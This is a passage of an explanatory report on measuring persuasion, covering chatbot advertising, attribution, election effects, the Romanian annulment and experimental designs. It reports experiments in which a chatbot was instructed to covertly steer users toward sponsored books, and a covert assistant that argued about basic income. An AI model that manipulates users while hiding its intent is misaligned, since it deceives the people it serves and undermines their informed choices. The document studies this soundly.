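After choosing, participants could keep the book or take $1 instead. Between 30.3% and 38.7% kept the book, with no significant difference between any two versions. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbot generated "genuine conviction", because people who had merely given in to pressure would have taken the cash more often.

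That goes beyond the evidence. With about 400 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference between groups is nearly 7 points. The persuasive chatbot raised sponsored choices about 41 points above the 20% baseline. If the people it won over had been 10 points less likely to keep their book, the rate for the whole group would have fallen by only about 4 points, which the experiment could easily have missed. Many participants also probably didn't care much which book they had chosen, since about two-thirds preferred a dollar to a book that cost several times as much.

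The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the choice again. The share of people keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each persuasive version, or roughly one in seven of those who had first kept it. In the search version it fell by 1.2 points, which was not statistically significant. Some of the people who changed their choice may have been reacting to learning that they had been in a study of manipulation.

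The persuasive chatbot clearly changed which product people chose, but it did not detectably change their willingness to give up cash for it. Nobody measured whether the participants read or enjoyed a book, so the experiment can't show whether the persuasion helped or harmed them in the long run. Real sponsors also wouldn't choose products at random. They might pay most to promote overpriced ones, or target people the product suits.

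### Advertisements in chatbots

Salvi and colleagues note that AI companies once called advertising in chat "uniquely unsettling" and a "last resort". In January 2026, Fortune reported that OpenAI would test advertisements below ChatGPT's answers for Americans using the free version or the $8-a-month plan. By the end of August, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), the advertisements were available in over 40 countries and earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year.

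Google sells ads in AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine. Sood (2026) reports in *Google AI Mode is getting more ads* that Google announced in October it was expanding them to ten more countries and, in the United States, to follow-up questions. Adegbola (2026) reports in *Google prepares to bring ads to the Gemini app* that by December Google was preparing to introduce ads in its separate Gemini app, after saying in January that it had no current plans to do so.

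OpenAI says its advertisements are clearly labelled, kept separate from ChatGPT's answers and don't influence them. If so, the 61% figure from the book experiment does not describe current ChatGPT. The version of the experiment that only placed sponsored books first is closer, but still not a good match, because ChatGPT's advertisements appear below the answer. The 61% figure shows what could happen if a company dropped this separation, which it could do just by instructing the model.

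Advertisers receive fairly little information about how people respond, and they see totals rather than individual conversations. In the early tests of ChatGPT ads, they got little more than counts of views and clicks, and two agency executives said they had yet to prove any business results, according to EMARKETER's *ChatGPT ads will soon reach more users*. OpenAI's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026) describes the tools the company has added since, including a *pixel*, a piece of code on the advertiser's website that reports purchases and other actions to OpenAI.

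Advertisers can't see the queries that OpenAI's system matches their ads to, and OpenAI has no plans to report on individual prompts, according to *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* (Southern, 2026). Google doesn't break results down by the turn of the conversation either, according to *Google AI Mode ads appear as deep as the fourth follow-up question* (Rijo, 2026). Withholding this data protects users' privacy, but it also means a shoe company can't tell whether a buyer had asked "which running shoes are good for bad knees?" or "where can I buy this company's shoes?" Someone who asked the second question would probably have bought the shoes anyway.

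### Sales that would have happened anyway

*Attribution* means giving an advertisement credit for a sale, usually because the buyer clicked on it or saw it shortly before. *Weight Watchers' ChatGPT Ads CPA ran 15.3% below benchmark, DV says* (Rijo, 2026) states that, since August, OpenAI has also reported purchases made within a day of seeing an advertisement without clicking on it. Attribution shows that an advertisement came before a sale, but not that it caused the sale.

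OpenAI's August announcement says that an online shop earned three times what it spent on ChatGPT advertisements over 28 days, but mentions no comparison group. Suppose a shop spends $1,000 and the tracking software credits the advertisements with 50 orders of $60 each, for a threefold return of $3,000. If 40 of the 50 customers would have ordered anyway, the advertisements produced ten orders, worth $600, and the shop lost $400 on them before counting the cost of the goods.

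The same problem affects comparisons between advertising channels. DoubleVerify, a company that sells advertising measurement, announced that Weight Watchers paid 15.3% less per attributed customer with ChatGPT advertisements than its usual search advertising benchmark. Rijo points out that the announcement omitted the spending, the dates and the number of customers. Even with those details, the figure would not show which channel was cheaper. Suppose an attributed customer costs $85 through ChatGPT and $100 through search, but only a quarter of the ChatGPT customers joined because of the advertisements, compared with half of the search customers. Each customer who joined because of the advertisements then costs $340 through ChatGPT and $200 through search.

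Better targeting can make attribution more misleading. OpenAI now lets advertisers bid for sales, and its system uses purchase data to learn which users are likely to act, according to EMARKETER's *ChatGPT ads shift from clicks to conversions*. Some of the users most likely to buy would do so without seeing an advertisement. The system could get better at finding these users, which would raise attributed sales even if the advertisements persuaded nobody.

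Attribution can also miss sales, such as when someone learns about a product from a chatbot and buys it in a shop a week later. The owner of the comparison website BestMoney credits ChatGPT advertisements with just over 1% of its finance conversions (actions such as sign-ups or purchases). But its marketing chief, Hila Gil-Dotan, argues for measuring "lift, not last click" (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT ads drive over 1% of BestMoney owner's finance conversions*). *Lift*, an assignment effect, is the difference in sales between people who could see the advertisement and a comparable group who could not.

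*Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2015) is the best-known demonstration of the problem. It describes large field experiments in which eBay stopped buying search advertisements in some places and continued elsewhere. The advertisements had no measurable short-term benefit when people searched for eBay by name. Someone who types "eBay" into a search engine is already trying to reach the site and can click the ordinary link instead. For other searches, advertisements influenced new and infrequent customers, but eBay spent most of the money on frequent customers, whose purchases the advertisements did not affect.

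Overall, the returns were a fraction of what non-experimental methods had suggested. Those methods overestimated the returns because of self-selection, as people who already mean to buy are more likely to click. ChatGPT advertisements may well work better than eBay's did, because people often ask a chatbot for advice before they have settled on a product. But the threefold return can't show that, because advertisements like eBay's would also have had a good attributed return.

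### Why experiments often can't settle it

Experiments solve the problem of selection bias, but advertising effects are often too small for even a very large experiment to measure well. In *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, Lewis and Rao (2015) analysed 25 experiments with large American retailers and brokerages. Most of the experiments reached millions of customers, yet the median confidence interval on the return on investment was more than 100 percentage points wide.

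This happens because an advertisement costs very little per person, while spending varies enormously. Most people buy nothing in a given week and a few spend hundreds of dollars. Lewis and Rao found that the standard deviation of sales was commonly about ten times the average. With two equal groups, the 95% margin of error on the return is

$$\frac{1.96 \times m \times \sigma \times \sqrt{2/n}}{c}$$

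where $m$ is the share of revenue that is profit, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of sales per person, $n$ is the number of people in each group and $c$ is the cost of advertising to one person.

Suppose people spend $10 on average, with a standard deviation of $100. The advertising costs 20 cents per person, and half of revenue is profit. With 500,000 people in each group, the margin of error on the advertising's return is 98 percentage points. If the advertising breaks even, a typical result would be consistent with both losing nearly all of the money and nearly doubling it. Reducing the margin to 25 points would require about 7.7 million people in each group.

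Such noisy results are easy to misreport, even by accident. In this example, the advertising raises sales by 40 cents per person, which is just enough to break even. About half of experiments would find a statistically significant increase, and those increases would average about 55 cents. If companies published only those experiments, the average published return would be nearly 40%, although the true return is zero.

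OpenAI is exploring experiments that compare areas with and without advertisements, according to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026). These experiments should be much more informative than attribution, and advertisers can run them using their own sales figures, without seeing anyone's conversations. One measurement partner has found a statistically significant lift for Dose, a wellness brand. It is hard to tell whether Dose is typical without knowing how many brands ran similar tests and what the results were.

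### Who gains from which claim

Companies that sell or measure advertising and campaign services benefit from findings of large effects. INCRMNTAL, an advertising measurement company that OpenAI lists as a measurement partner, wrote that the first data on ChatGPT advertisements showed that the channel "matters now". Agencies also benefit when clients move money into a new channel. AdNews' *Advertisers say ChatGPT Ads have closed the measurement gap* (2026) describes improvements such as conversion tracking and pay-per-click pricing, neither of which shows what people would have bought without the advertisements.

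Platforms benefit if advertisers believe that their influence on users is large and regulators believe that it is small. In its August announcement, OpenAI promotes the threefold return and assures readers that advertising doesn't influence ChatGPT's answers. Meta sells advertising meant to change what people buy, and it took part in the 2020 experiments that found no measurable effect of its feed algorithms on political attitudes. These claims are compatible because they are about different outcomes. An advertisement below an unbiased answer can still sell shoes, and a feed that sells shoes may not make anyone more partisan. But neither a null result for polarisation nor strong shoe sales are evidence of whether political advertisements work.

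AI developers want their products to seem capable but harmless. Anthropic, which holds the logs, is the source of the 0.51% figure for conversations about elections, which makes Claude look politically unimportant. Google's own researchers, however, found that Gemini could change people's beliefs and some of their choices. A result that is awkward for the company is more credible than a flattering one, though companies also decide which studies to publish.

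Researchers gain from striking results, which attract journals and journalists. Salvi and colleagues write that the chatbot instructed to hide its intent "doubled" the rate of sponsored choices compared with placement alone. In their figures, its rate was 1.8 times that of search and 1.5 times that of the chatbot that only placed sponsored books first. This small error makes the result sound more dramatic.

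A claim can be true even if its source has a stake in it. *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2013), an earlier version of Lewis and Rao's paper, lists their employers as Google and Microsoft. Both companies sell advertising and had little to gain from that title. eBay, by contrast, was buying advertisements, so it stood to save money by finding out that they didn't work.

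Several safeguards make it easier to trust interested parties. Salvi and colleagues registered their predictions in advance, so readers can see that three of them failed. They had expected labels to reduce persuasion, chatbots to increase the share of people who kept their book, and people to stick with their choice after learning about the sponsorship. Velez and colleagues put the small effect of their covert assistant in their paper's title, which makes the result hard to overlook. Outside access to data also helps. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) examines who sees advertisements on ChatGPT's cheaper plans. To measure how the advertisements affect purchases, outsiders would also need a randomly chosen group of users who don't see them, which only OpenAI can create within ChatGPT.

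### Texting voters

These problems could arise in AI campaign texting. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that a growing number of campaigns in the 2026 midterms used chatbots to text voters. The chatbots work from campaign-approved material and can hold thousands of conversations a day. They record what voters care about and sometimes try to change their minds. One candidate who used them was Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, who was "personally pretty against AI" but wanted voters to feel listened to.

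A company selling this service could truthfully advertise thousands of conversations a day, but that only measures reach. It could also report how many voters ended the conversation by promising their support. That count has the same flaw as attribution, because many of those voters would have supported the candidate anyway.

CBS News reports that early research suggests AI-driven persuasion can work. However, most experiments on persuasive chatbots paid people to have the conversation, so a vendor that multiplied the effects they measured by the number of texts it sent would greatly exaggerate its influence.

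A campaign could test the service by randomly choosing some voters to receive no texts, then comparing both groups' turnout in official records. Suppose each group has 100,000 voters, and 2,000 of those texted have a conversation that raises their turnout by 5 percentage points. The texts would produce 100 additional voters, raising turnout in the texted group by 0.1 percentage points, but the test's margin of error is about 0.4 percentage points. Like many of the advertisers Lewis and Rao studied, the campaign probably couldn't tell whether it had wasted its money, though the vendor could still advertise 2,000 conversations.

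## Elections, policy and other collective outcomes

Whether a change in behaviour, such as a hundred extra people voting, affects a collective outcome depends partly on the kind of outcome. Some outcomes are totals, such as the number of people vaccinated in a city, and every changed decision moves the total slightly. Others, including elections and most votes on policy, have a threshold. For example, if a parliament considers petitions for debate once they have 100,000 signatures, 12,000 extra signatures would get a petition considered if it would otherwise have had 95,000, but not if it would otherwise have had 40,000. The chatbot that persuaded people to sign could be equally effective in both cases.

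### A worked example

Suppose ten million people vote in a contest between two candidates. Of these, 40% use an AI assistant, 5% of the users have a persuasive conversation with it, and 5% of those people switch candidate as a result. The number of switchers is

$$10{,}000{,}000 \times 0.40 \times 0.05 \times 0.05 = 10{,}000$$

If 10,000 people switch candidates in an election with 10 million votes, the margin changes by 20,000 votes, or 0.2 percentage points, because each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other. If the same 10,000 people would otherwise have stayed at home, the margin would change by only about 0.1 points.

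The table varies one input at a time and keeps the others as they were.

| Input | Value in the example | Change in margin with a lower value | Change in margin with a higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters who use an assistant | 40% | 0.1 points (at 20%) | 0.3 points (at 60%) |
| Users who have a persuasive conversation | 5% | 0.04 points (at 1%) | 0.64 points (at 16%) |
| Those who then switch candidate | 5% | 0.04 points (at 1%) | 0.4 points (at 10%) |
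| Switchers who move towards the same candidate | 100% | 0.04 points (at 60%) | – |

Surveys have measured the first input reasonably well, and about half of American adults say they have used a chatbot. The second is mostly a guess. Just before the 2026 midterms, 8% of American adults, or about 16% of chatbot users, were using chatbots for election information, but the chatbots didn't necessarily argue for any candidate.

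Experiments have measured something close to the third input, under favourable conditions. In the three elections that Lin and colleagues studied, rival chatbots produced differences of 2.2 to 9.8 points in stated vote choice, measured right after a paid conversation. Nobody seems to have measured the fourth input in ordinary use.

The margin changes by 400 votes with the lowest value of each of the first three inputs, and by 192,000 votes, or 1.9 points, with the highest. This almost 500-fold range does not account for any switching in the opposite direction.

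### Why individual effects do not simply add up

The fourth input matters most when both sides campaign. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues removed all political advertisements from some users' feeds for the six weeks before the 2020 American presidential election, in *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram*. Users who kept the advertisements mostly saw those of their own party. The researchers estimated that seeing them raised Joe Biden's margin among Democrats by 2.3 points and Donald Trump's among Republicans by 1.3. Neither estimate is statistically distinguishable from zero, but if both were exactly right, the two campaigns together would have moved the margin in this 60% Democratic sample by about 0.9 points. Either party would then have lost votes by stopping alone, even though the two sides' advertisements largely offset each other.

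People whom a chatbot wins over can persuade others in turn. If every ten of them persuade two more, and those persuade others at the same rate, 10,000 switchers become 12,500. *Maps Without Destinations?* (Langlois-Berthelot and Janin, 2026) cites an experiment on 61 million Facebook users in which messages influenced voting partly through friends and friends of friends. Friends can also argue someone back out of a new opinion. An ordinary experiment may miss either effect. If people in the treatment group pass an argument on to people in the control group, for example, the control group's opinions shift too, and the difference between the groups shrinks.

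Exposure can also produce backlash. *Measuring the Effects of Influence Operations* (Bateman, Hickok and colleagues, 2021) describes a study in Taiwan in which people appeared more likely to vote for candidates endorsed by China after repeated exposure to foreign-supported television. The effect reversed among people who already disliked China or who connected the channel with the Chinese government. The same broadcasts could therefore lose votes for those candidates if they reached more of these people.

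Some votes shift in places where they can't change the result. Suppose the ten million voters live in ten equal districts that elect one representative each, and the 10,000 switchers are spread evenly. The margin in each district then changes by 2,000 votes, which is enough to reverse a result decided by 1,500 votes but not one decided by 50,000. If the assistant's users live mainly in safe districts, the same 10,000 switches may change no seats.

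Finally, each election happens only once. Researchers can compare thousands of voters who received a message with thousands who didn't, but they can't observe the same election without the campaign. Comparing the result with opinion polls doesn't help much, because polls are often wrong by far more than 0.2 points.

### Russian accounts on Twitter in 2016

In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) tried to connect an influence operation with votes. The Internet Research Agency was closely linked to the Russian government, and its accounts posed as Americans. The polling company YouGov surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users in April 2016 and again just before the presidential election, and afterwards asked how they had voted. The researchers collected the posts of every account these users followed. They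 couldn't tell which posts anyone had looked at, so their measure of exposure is closer to reach.

One per cent of the users accounted for 70% of the Russian posts in people's timelines. Strong Republicans received about nine times as many as Democrats or independents, so the posts went mostly to people who probably supported Trump already. In the last month of the campaign, the average user's timeline contained about 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news organisations and 35 from politicians.

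The researchers then examined whether people with more Russian posts in their timelines had moved towards Trump since April. They estimated that the posts had reduced Trump's vote by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from a reduction of 1.15 to an increase of 0.78. For comparison, they note that Trump won Wisconsin by 0.77 points. (Michigan and Pennsylvania were closer, but Hillary Clinton would have needed all three.)

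This comparison needs two adjustments, which work in opposite directions. Eady and colleagues counted a switch from Clinton to Trump as +1 and the reverse as −1, so 0.78 points means a net 0.78% of people switched. Each switch changes the margin by two votes, so the upper limit is a change in the margin of about 1.6 points, twice Trump's lead in Wisconsin. But this limit applies only to Twitter users, who were about 21% of adults. Across the whole electorate, the limit is about 0.3 points, too small to have reversed the result in Wisconsin. That assumes Twitter users voted at the same rate as everyone else and those in Wisconsin responded like the rest of the sample.

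The interval accounts only for chance, and the study was not an experiment. Comparing people with their own earlier preferences removes the influence of stable traits, but people with many Russian posts in their timelines could still have been changing their minds for other reasons. The study's limits on attitude change are also fairly loose. For 17 of 18 outcomes, it could exclude only effects above 0.2 standard deviations, a threshold almost six times the effect of the covert assistant that Velez and colleagues tested for eight weeks.

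The study by Eady and colleagues didn't cover other platforms or Russia's alleged hacking. They suggest that the operation's largest effect may have been to convince Americans that it had worked, which could have reduced trust in elections even if the operation changed no votes.

### Removing advertisements and deactivating accounts

The advertising experiment came from the same collaboration with Meta as the 2020 feed experiments. Researchers studied 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users, and removed political advertisements from the feeds of a randomly chosen group for six weeks. Facebook users who kept the advertisements saw 132 on average during that time. After adjusting for the number of tests, the researchers found no detectable effect on any of their nine main outcomes, which included knowledge, polarisation, turnout and vote choice.

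According to the article, the experiment rules out effects larger than 0.0069 "percentage points" on self-reported turnout and 0.027 on Trump's margin. But the article's calculations of votes per dollar treat figures of this kind as shares of people, so the limits are really 0.69 and 2.7 percentage points. The experiment therefore excludes a large effect on turnout, but not a change in the margin large enough to decide a close election.

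The results also don't show that the campaigns wasted their money. They rule out only returns above 30 net votes per $1,000, and an earlier estimate for television advertising was about six. Many of the advertisements weren't meant to change votes. Of the presidential advertisements that Facebook users saw, 46% were for fundraising and 26% were for persuasion.

In *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) paid 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users to deactivate their accounts temporarily. A randomly chosen 27% received $150 to deactivate for the six weeks before the election, and the rest received $25 to deactivate for one week.

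Leaving either platform raised or lowered turnout by no more than about 1.6 points. Leaving Facebook seemed to reduce Trump's margin by 2.6 points, equivalent to 1.3% of participants switching from Trump to Biden. After adjustment for the number of outcomes tested, the effect narrowly missed the researchers' preset significance threshold. It may well be a fluke, since leaving Facebook hardly changed how favourably people rated Trump.

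The table gives the three studies' results as effects on the margin between the candidates. Each result is the effect of having the posts, the advertisements or the platform, not of removing them.

| Study | Comparison | Change in margin (percentage points) | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eady and colleagues | Russian posts or none, Twitter users | 0.4 towards Clinton | 2.3 towards Clinton to 1.6 towards Trump (90%) |
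| Allcott and colleagues, advertisements | Political advertisements or none, Facebook users | 2.0 towards the user's own party | 0.2 away from it to 4.2 towards it (95%) |
| Allcott and colleagues, deactivation | Using Facebook or leaving it | 2.6 towards Trump | 0.5 to 4.6 towards Trump (95%) |

All three intervals are about four points wide, so none of these studies could have detected the 0.2-point change in the worked example. To reduce the margin of error in the Facebook deactivation experiment to 0.2 points, the researchers would have needed about 100 times as many participants, or roughly two million.

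Even a larger experiment would miss some effects. Someone who left Facebook for a few weeks still had friends who used it and still watched news programmes that covered what was spreading there. If everyone left, the friends and the programmes would change too. Allcott and colleagues call these "general equilibrium" effects and warn that their experiment can't measure them. An experiment that took chatbots away from a few thousand voters couldn't measure them either.

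### Eighty-two studies of influence operations

The study of Taiwan comes from a review by Laura Courchesne, Jacob Shapiro and Isra Thange, which Bateman and colleagues summarise. The reviewers found 82 studies, published between 1995 and 2020, that met minimum statistical standards and compared people exposed to an influence operation with people who weren't. Some of these operations changed beliefs or behaviour. In Ukraine, for instance, people repeatedly exposed to Russian-backed television appeared more likely to vote for pro-Russian candidates.

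There is little evidence about foreign influence campaigns on social media, the kind of operation that most worries governments. Only 21 of the studies covered social media, and only one of those examined a foreign government's attempt to sway voters. That study was also about the Internet Research Agency and found no effect, but its data covered one month in late 2017, a year after the election and after Twitter had removed many of the accounts.

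The strongest findings are about either several years of exposure to traditional media or several days of exposure to social media. None of the studies measured effects over weeks or months, the length of an election campaign. *Mass media propaganda and social influence*, a re-analysis of the same studies, also finds that influence operations can work, but that the effects are small.

The review also covers collective outcomes other than elections. One study found that bursts of social media activity by the far-right German party AfD had a modest but detectable effect on local racially motivated violence. This outcome is a total, with no threshold that an effect must cross to change it. It also varies between places and weeks, so researchers can compare many observations instead of relying on one.

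### Performance and effectiveness

Military assessors distinguish *measures of performance*, which count what an operation produces, such as messages sent or people reached, from *measures of effectiveness*, which record whether the intended change happened. *Measuring Information Effects* (Bragg, 2021), a workshop report for the American military's Joint Staff, gives the example of a government activity promoted on Twitter. The number of retweets measures performance, while a survey showing that more people know about the government's message measures effectiveness.

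Whether a survey measures effectiveness depends on the goal. This one measures success if the government only wanted people to have heard of its activity, but if it wanted them to support a treaty, recall is still several steps short of that. Bragg writes that assessors without a clear goal tend to confuse the two kinds of measure, or to choose the ones that help their careers. The workshop's participants recommended that the people who plan an operation should not also assess it. They also pointed out that measuring a change requires measuring the starting point first.

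Langlois-Berthelot and Janin argue that assessors also need to estimate what people would have done without an influence operation. AI companies publish figures about covert operations on their systems, such as numbers of accounts, posts and views, but these are only measures of performance.

### The annulled Romanian election

In December 2024, Romania's Constitutional Court had to weigh evidence that was mostly about performance. Călin Georgescu, an independent candidate, had unexpectedly won the first round of the presidential election on 24 November with 22.94% of the vote. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Călin Georgescu against Romania* (2025), the Constitutional Court validated the result on 2 December, after a recount. Two days later the president declassified intelligence notes about the campaign, and on 6 December the Constitutional Court unanimously annulled the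 whole election, two days before the run-off.

The Constitutional Court of Romania's judgment, *Hotărârea nr.32 din 6 decembrie 2024* (2024), relies on those notes. The court found that one candidate, whom it doesn't name, had benefited from aggressive promotion that broke electoral law and abused social media algorithms. Promotional material lacked the labels the law requires for election advertising. The candidate had reported spending nothing, which the court considered incompatible with the scale of the campaign. The court concluded that voters had been misinformed and that the candidates had not had equal opportunities.

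The English summary *Annulment of the electoral process for the election of the President* (Dobrescu, 2025) uses the phrase "vote rigging", but the Romanian expression means manipulation of the vote. The court did not find that anyone had falsified ballots.

The judgment states that the candidate's preferential treatment on social media distorted the will of the voters, but it doesn't estimate how many people saw the material, how many votes it changed or what the result would otherwise have been. The court reasoned that one candidate's exposure reduced the exposure of the others in direct proportion. Even if that is right, a change in what people could see doesn't show how they voted. The judgment mentions artificial intelligence several times without describing any AI system or what it did, and it does not name Russia.

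Georgescu finished about 350,000 votes ahead of the third-placed candidate. To put him in the run-off, the campaign would have had to supply roughly that many votes, or half as many if it took them all from that candidate. A far smaller effect could have decided who faced him, because fewer than 3,000 votes separated second place from third. The judgment discusses neither possibility.

No other court has established whether irregularities affected the outcome of the Romanian election. The European Court of Human Rights rejected Georgescu's main complaint without assessing the evidence, because the right to free elections he invoked covers the choice of a legislature, not of a president with powers as limited as Romania's. In *Conditions and legal standards that could permit a constitutional court to invalidate* (2025), the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional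 law, also declined to examine the facts of the case, but it set out general standards. According to the summary in Bursa's *Venice Commission*, a court can justify annulling an election only if proven irregularities had a real impact on the outcome. The Romanian judgment contains nothing that would meet this test.

Two years later, Romanian politicians were still arguing about why the court had annulled the election. Popescu's *Nicușor Dan* (2026) reports that President Dan said in November 2026 that the reason was undeclared spending, not Russian influence. The spending was only one of the court's grounds. 24 Канал's *Російський слід у виборах Румунії* (2026) reports that on 3 December Dan said Georgescu had links to Russia and had benefited from a Russian disinformation campaign, and promised a report with details. Both statements could be true, since a campaign can exist without being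 the legal reason for an annulment. Proof of Russian involvement would show who was behind the campaign, but not how many votes it changed.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

Laws differ in how far along the chain from message to outcome they require proof. Rules on labelling and campaign spending apply to conduct, so a regulator can enforce them without showing that anybody changed their mind. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which bans certain uses of AI outright, asks for more. Its ban on manipulation has several elements:

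- An AI system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The objective or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- People therefore take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
- This causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

Conversation logs and a company's instructions to its model could establish the first element. The third depends on what people would have done otherwise, so the best evidence for it would be a randomised experiment. Proving one doesn't prove the other. In Akbulut and colleagues' public policy experiments, for instance, Gemini was not clearly more effective when it was more manipulative.

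Persuading someone does not by itself impair their ability to make decisions. A chatbot that changes someone's vote with accurate arguments, for example, has probably left that ability intact.

The last element, significant harm, is the hardest to apply to elections. The Act's preamble mentions harm to physical health, psychological health and financial interests in particular. Losing savings after a chatbot's deceptive investment advice easily fits this description. It is less clear whether a voter who chooses a different candidate has suffered significant harm, or who else has. But Article 5 covers likely harm and doesn't require proof that an election result changed, so in that respect its test is easier to meet than the Venice Commission's test for annulment.

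Another part of the Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are intended to influence the outcome of an election or how people vote, whether or not they change any votes. There is an exception for tools such as campaign-planning software whose output voters don't see directly. High-risk systems are legal but have to meet additional requirements. A general-purpose chatbot that influences voters without being intended to would probably fall outside this category, however large its effect.

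## Study designs that separate the steps

An experiment measures the effect of whatever the researchers randomise. Velez and colleagues randomly gave some people an assistant that brought up basic income and argued about it, so they measured the combined effect. To separate the two, they would have needed another group whose assistant brought up the subject without taking a side. Researchers studying news, canvassing and advertising have developed several designs that isolate one step at a time, and most of them would also work for chatbots.

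### Encouraging people to look

An *encouragement design* randomly assigns encouragement to see a message, rather than the message itself. *The Impact of Media Censorship* (Chen and Yang, 2019) used this design with about 1,800 university students in Beijing, giving randomly chosen students free tools to bypass China's internet censorship for 18 months. Free access alone did not lead students to seek out politically sensitive news.

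The researchers also encouraged some of the students with access to visit blocked Western news sites for four months. According to a summary by Lantern, a censorship-circumvention project, they paid $2.50 for each quiz that required a visit to the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*. These students kept reading after the payments stopped, and their knowledge, beliefs, attitudes and intended behaviour changed substantially.

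In Chen and Yang's experiment, most students given only access to uncensored news did not read it. If Chen and Yang had randomised only access, they would have found little effect and might have concluded that uncensored news doesn't change minds. An experiment that handed out free chatbot subscriptions before an election could mislead in the same way.

If encouragement works only through exposure, dividing its effect by the extra exposure it produces gives the effect of exposure among the people reached. A paid quiz could violate this assumption because it also gives students a reason to remember what they read and may suggest that the researchers approve of the material.

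Velez and colleagues came close to running an encouragement experiment when they added the economic news story and topic suggestions to their assistant. They estimated that reaching as many people without these additions would have taken 11 more weeks. But everyone received them. If they had given the additions to only a random half, they could have measured how much the additions increased exposure and used the control group to test whether the news story changed opinions by itself.

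### Giving the comparison group a placebo

In *placebo-controlled delivery*, researchers try to reach everyone in the same way and randomise the message given to those they reach. For example, a canvasser knocks on every door on a list and gives whoever answers either the persuasive message or an unrelated one. The researchers then compare only the people who answered, which isolates acceptance of the message because all of them were reachable.

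With equal groups, the placebo design needs fewer visits for a given precision whenever canvassers reach less than half of the households. Suppose they reach a share $c$. Without a placebo, the households they miss dilute the effect, so the number of visits needed is proportional to $2/c^2$. With a placebo, the researchers can leave those households out, but half of the visits go to delivering the placebo, so the number is proportional to $4/c$. At the 28% contact rate in New Haven, the placebo design would need about 44% fewer visits.

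Broockman, Kalla and Sekhon (2017), in *The Design of Field Experiments With Survey Outcomes*, recommend combining placebos with three other practices: recruiting people for online surveys from a defined list, such as a voter file; surveying them before the treatment; and combining several questions into one index. The practices work better together, and using at least two can make an otherwise unaffordable experiment feasible. The eight-week experiment used all four, with the chat about autumn as the placebo.

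A placebo group is a valid comparison only if it is similar to the treatment group until the message begins. If one invitation offers a chat about immigration and the other a chat about autumn, different kinds of people will accept. The groups can also become different later if people quit an argument more often than a pleasant chat.

### Letting some people choose

de Benedictis-Kessner, Baum and colleagues (2019), in *Persuading the Enemy*, studied partisan media with a design that accounts for people's choices. Participants first stated which media they preferred. Chance then decided who could choose freely and who had to watch what the researchers assigned.

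For a chatbot, researchers could let one random group choose between a political conversation and an unrelated one, assign a second group to the political conversation and assign a third to the unrelated one. If a share $s$ of the first group chooses politics, and each $\bar{y}$ is a group's average change in opinion, then

$$\text{effect on people who choose politics} = \frac{\bar{y}_{\text{choice}} - \bar{y}_{\text{unrelated}}}{s}$$

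$$\text{effect on everyone else} = \frac{\bar{y}_{\text{political}} - \bar{y}_{\text{choice}}}{1-s}$$

In the earlier example based on Hovland's argument, a fifth of people chose politics. Average opinion moved by 8.4 points when everyone had the conversation and by 0.4 when people could choose. If opinion in the unrelated group did not change, the formulas correctly give 2 points for the people who choose politics and 10 for everyone else.

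With only two options, researchers can do this without asking about preferences. With three or more, they need people's stated preferences, for instance to estimate how a left-wing chatbot would affect people who would have picked a right-wing one. People don't always choose what they said they would, but researchers can use the free-choice group to measure how often this happens and calculate how much it might change the result. De Benedictis-Kessner and colleagues found that partisan media could polarise both its regular audience and people who would not normally watch it.

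The method assumes that a conversation has the same effect whether a person chose it or not. This assumption would fail if people resented having to discuss politics and stopped paying attention. The survey also lets people choose between only two conversations, while their phones give them far more options.

### Logging who would have seen the message

On a platform, exposure depends on the company's software as well as on users. An advertiser can withhold an advertisement from a random group, called a *holdout*, but usually can't tell who in that group would have seen it. Often 3% or less of eligible people see an advertisement, and the rest add only noise to the comparison.

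Showing the holdout a placebo advertisement does not solve the problem, because the platform delivers the two advertisements to different kinds of people (divergent delivery). Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer (2016), in *Ghost Ads*, give the example of a campaign for expensive women's shoes with a sea turtle charity as the placebo. The platform shows the shoe advertisement mainly to people interested in fashion, who would buy more shoes than the people shown the charity advertisement even without the campaign.

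In the researchers' solution, the platform runs a simulated auction for every user with the advertisement included, and flags the users who would have been shown it. It then runs the real auction, leaving the advertisement out for the holdout. Flagged people in the holdout see whatever would have replaced the advertisement, which may be a competitor's. The researchers compare everyone flagged in the two groups:

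$$\text{effect} = \frac{\bar{y}_{\text{flagged, treatment}} - \bar{y}_{\text{flagged, holdout}}}{\text{share of flagged people in treatment who saw the advertisement}}$$

Johnson and colleagues tested this on an online sports retailer's advertisements, which targeted people who had already looked at its products. About 99.9% of the flagged people in the treatment group saw an advertisement, and the flags missed only 3.2% of those who saw one. The campaign raised sales by about 11%, even though the people it targeted might well have bought anyway.

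If 3% of people would see a message, comparing only those flagged as people who would see it requires about a thirtieth as many people as comparing the whole groups. However, only the first exposure is comparable between groups. After that, a user in the treatment group may click, and the platform may respond by showing the advertisement more often. A comparison of people who saw ten advertisements with people who would have seen ten could therefore be badly biased.

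A chatbot company could do something similar by checking, for each message from a holdout user, whether a persuasive version of the assistant would have raised the topic. The company would log the answer and send the ordinary reply. This would help most with rare topics. In the eight-week experiment, abortion came up in about one conversation for every 40 people, so without such a log, a test of persuasion about abortion would need at least 40 times as many people.

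### Randomising whole districts

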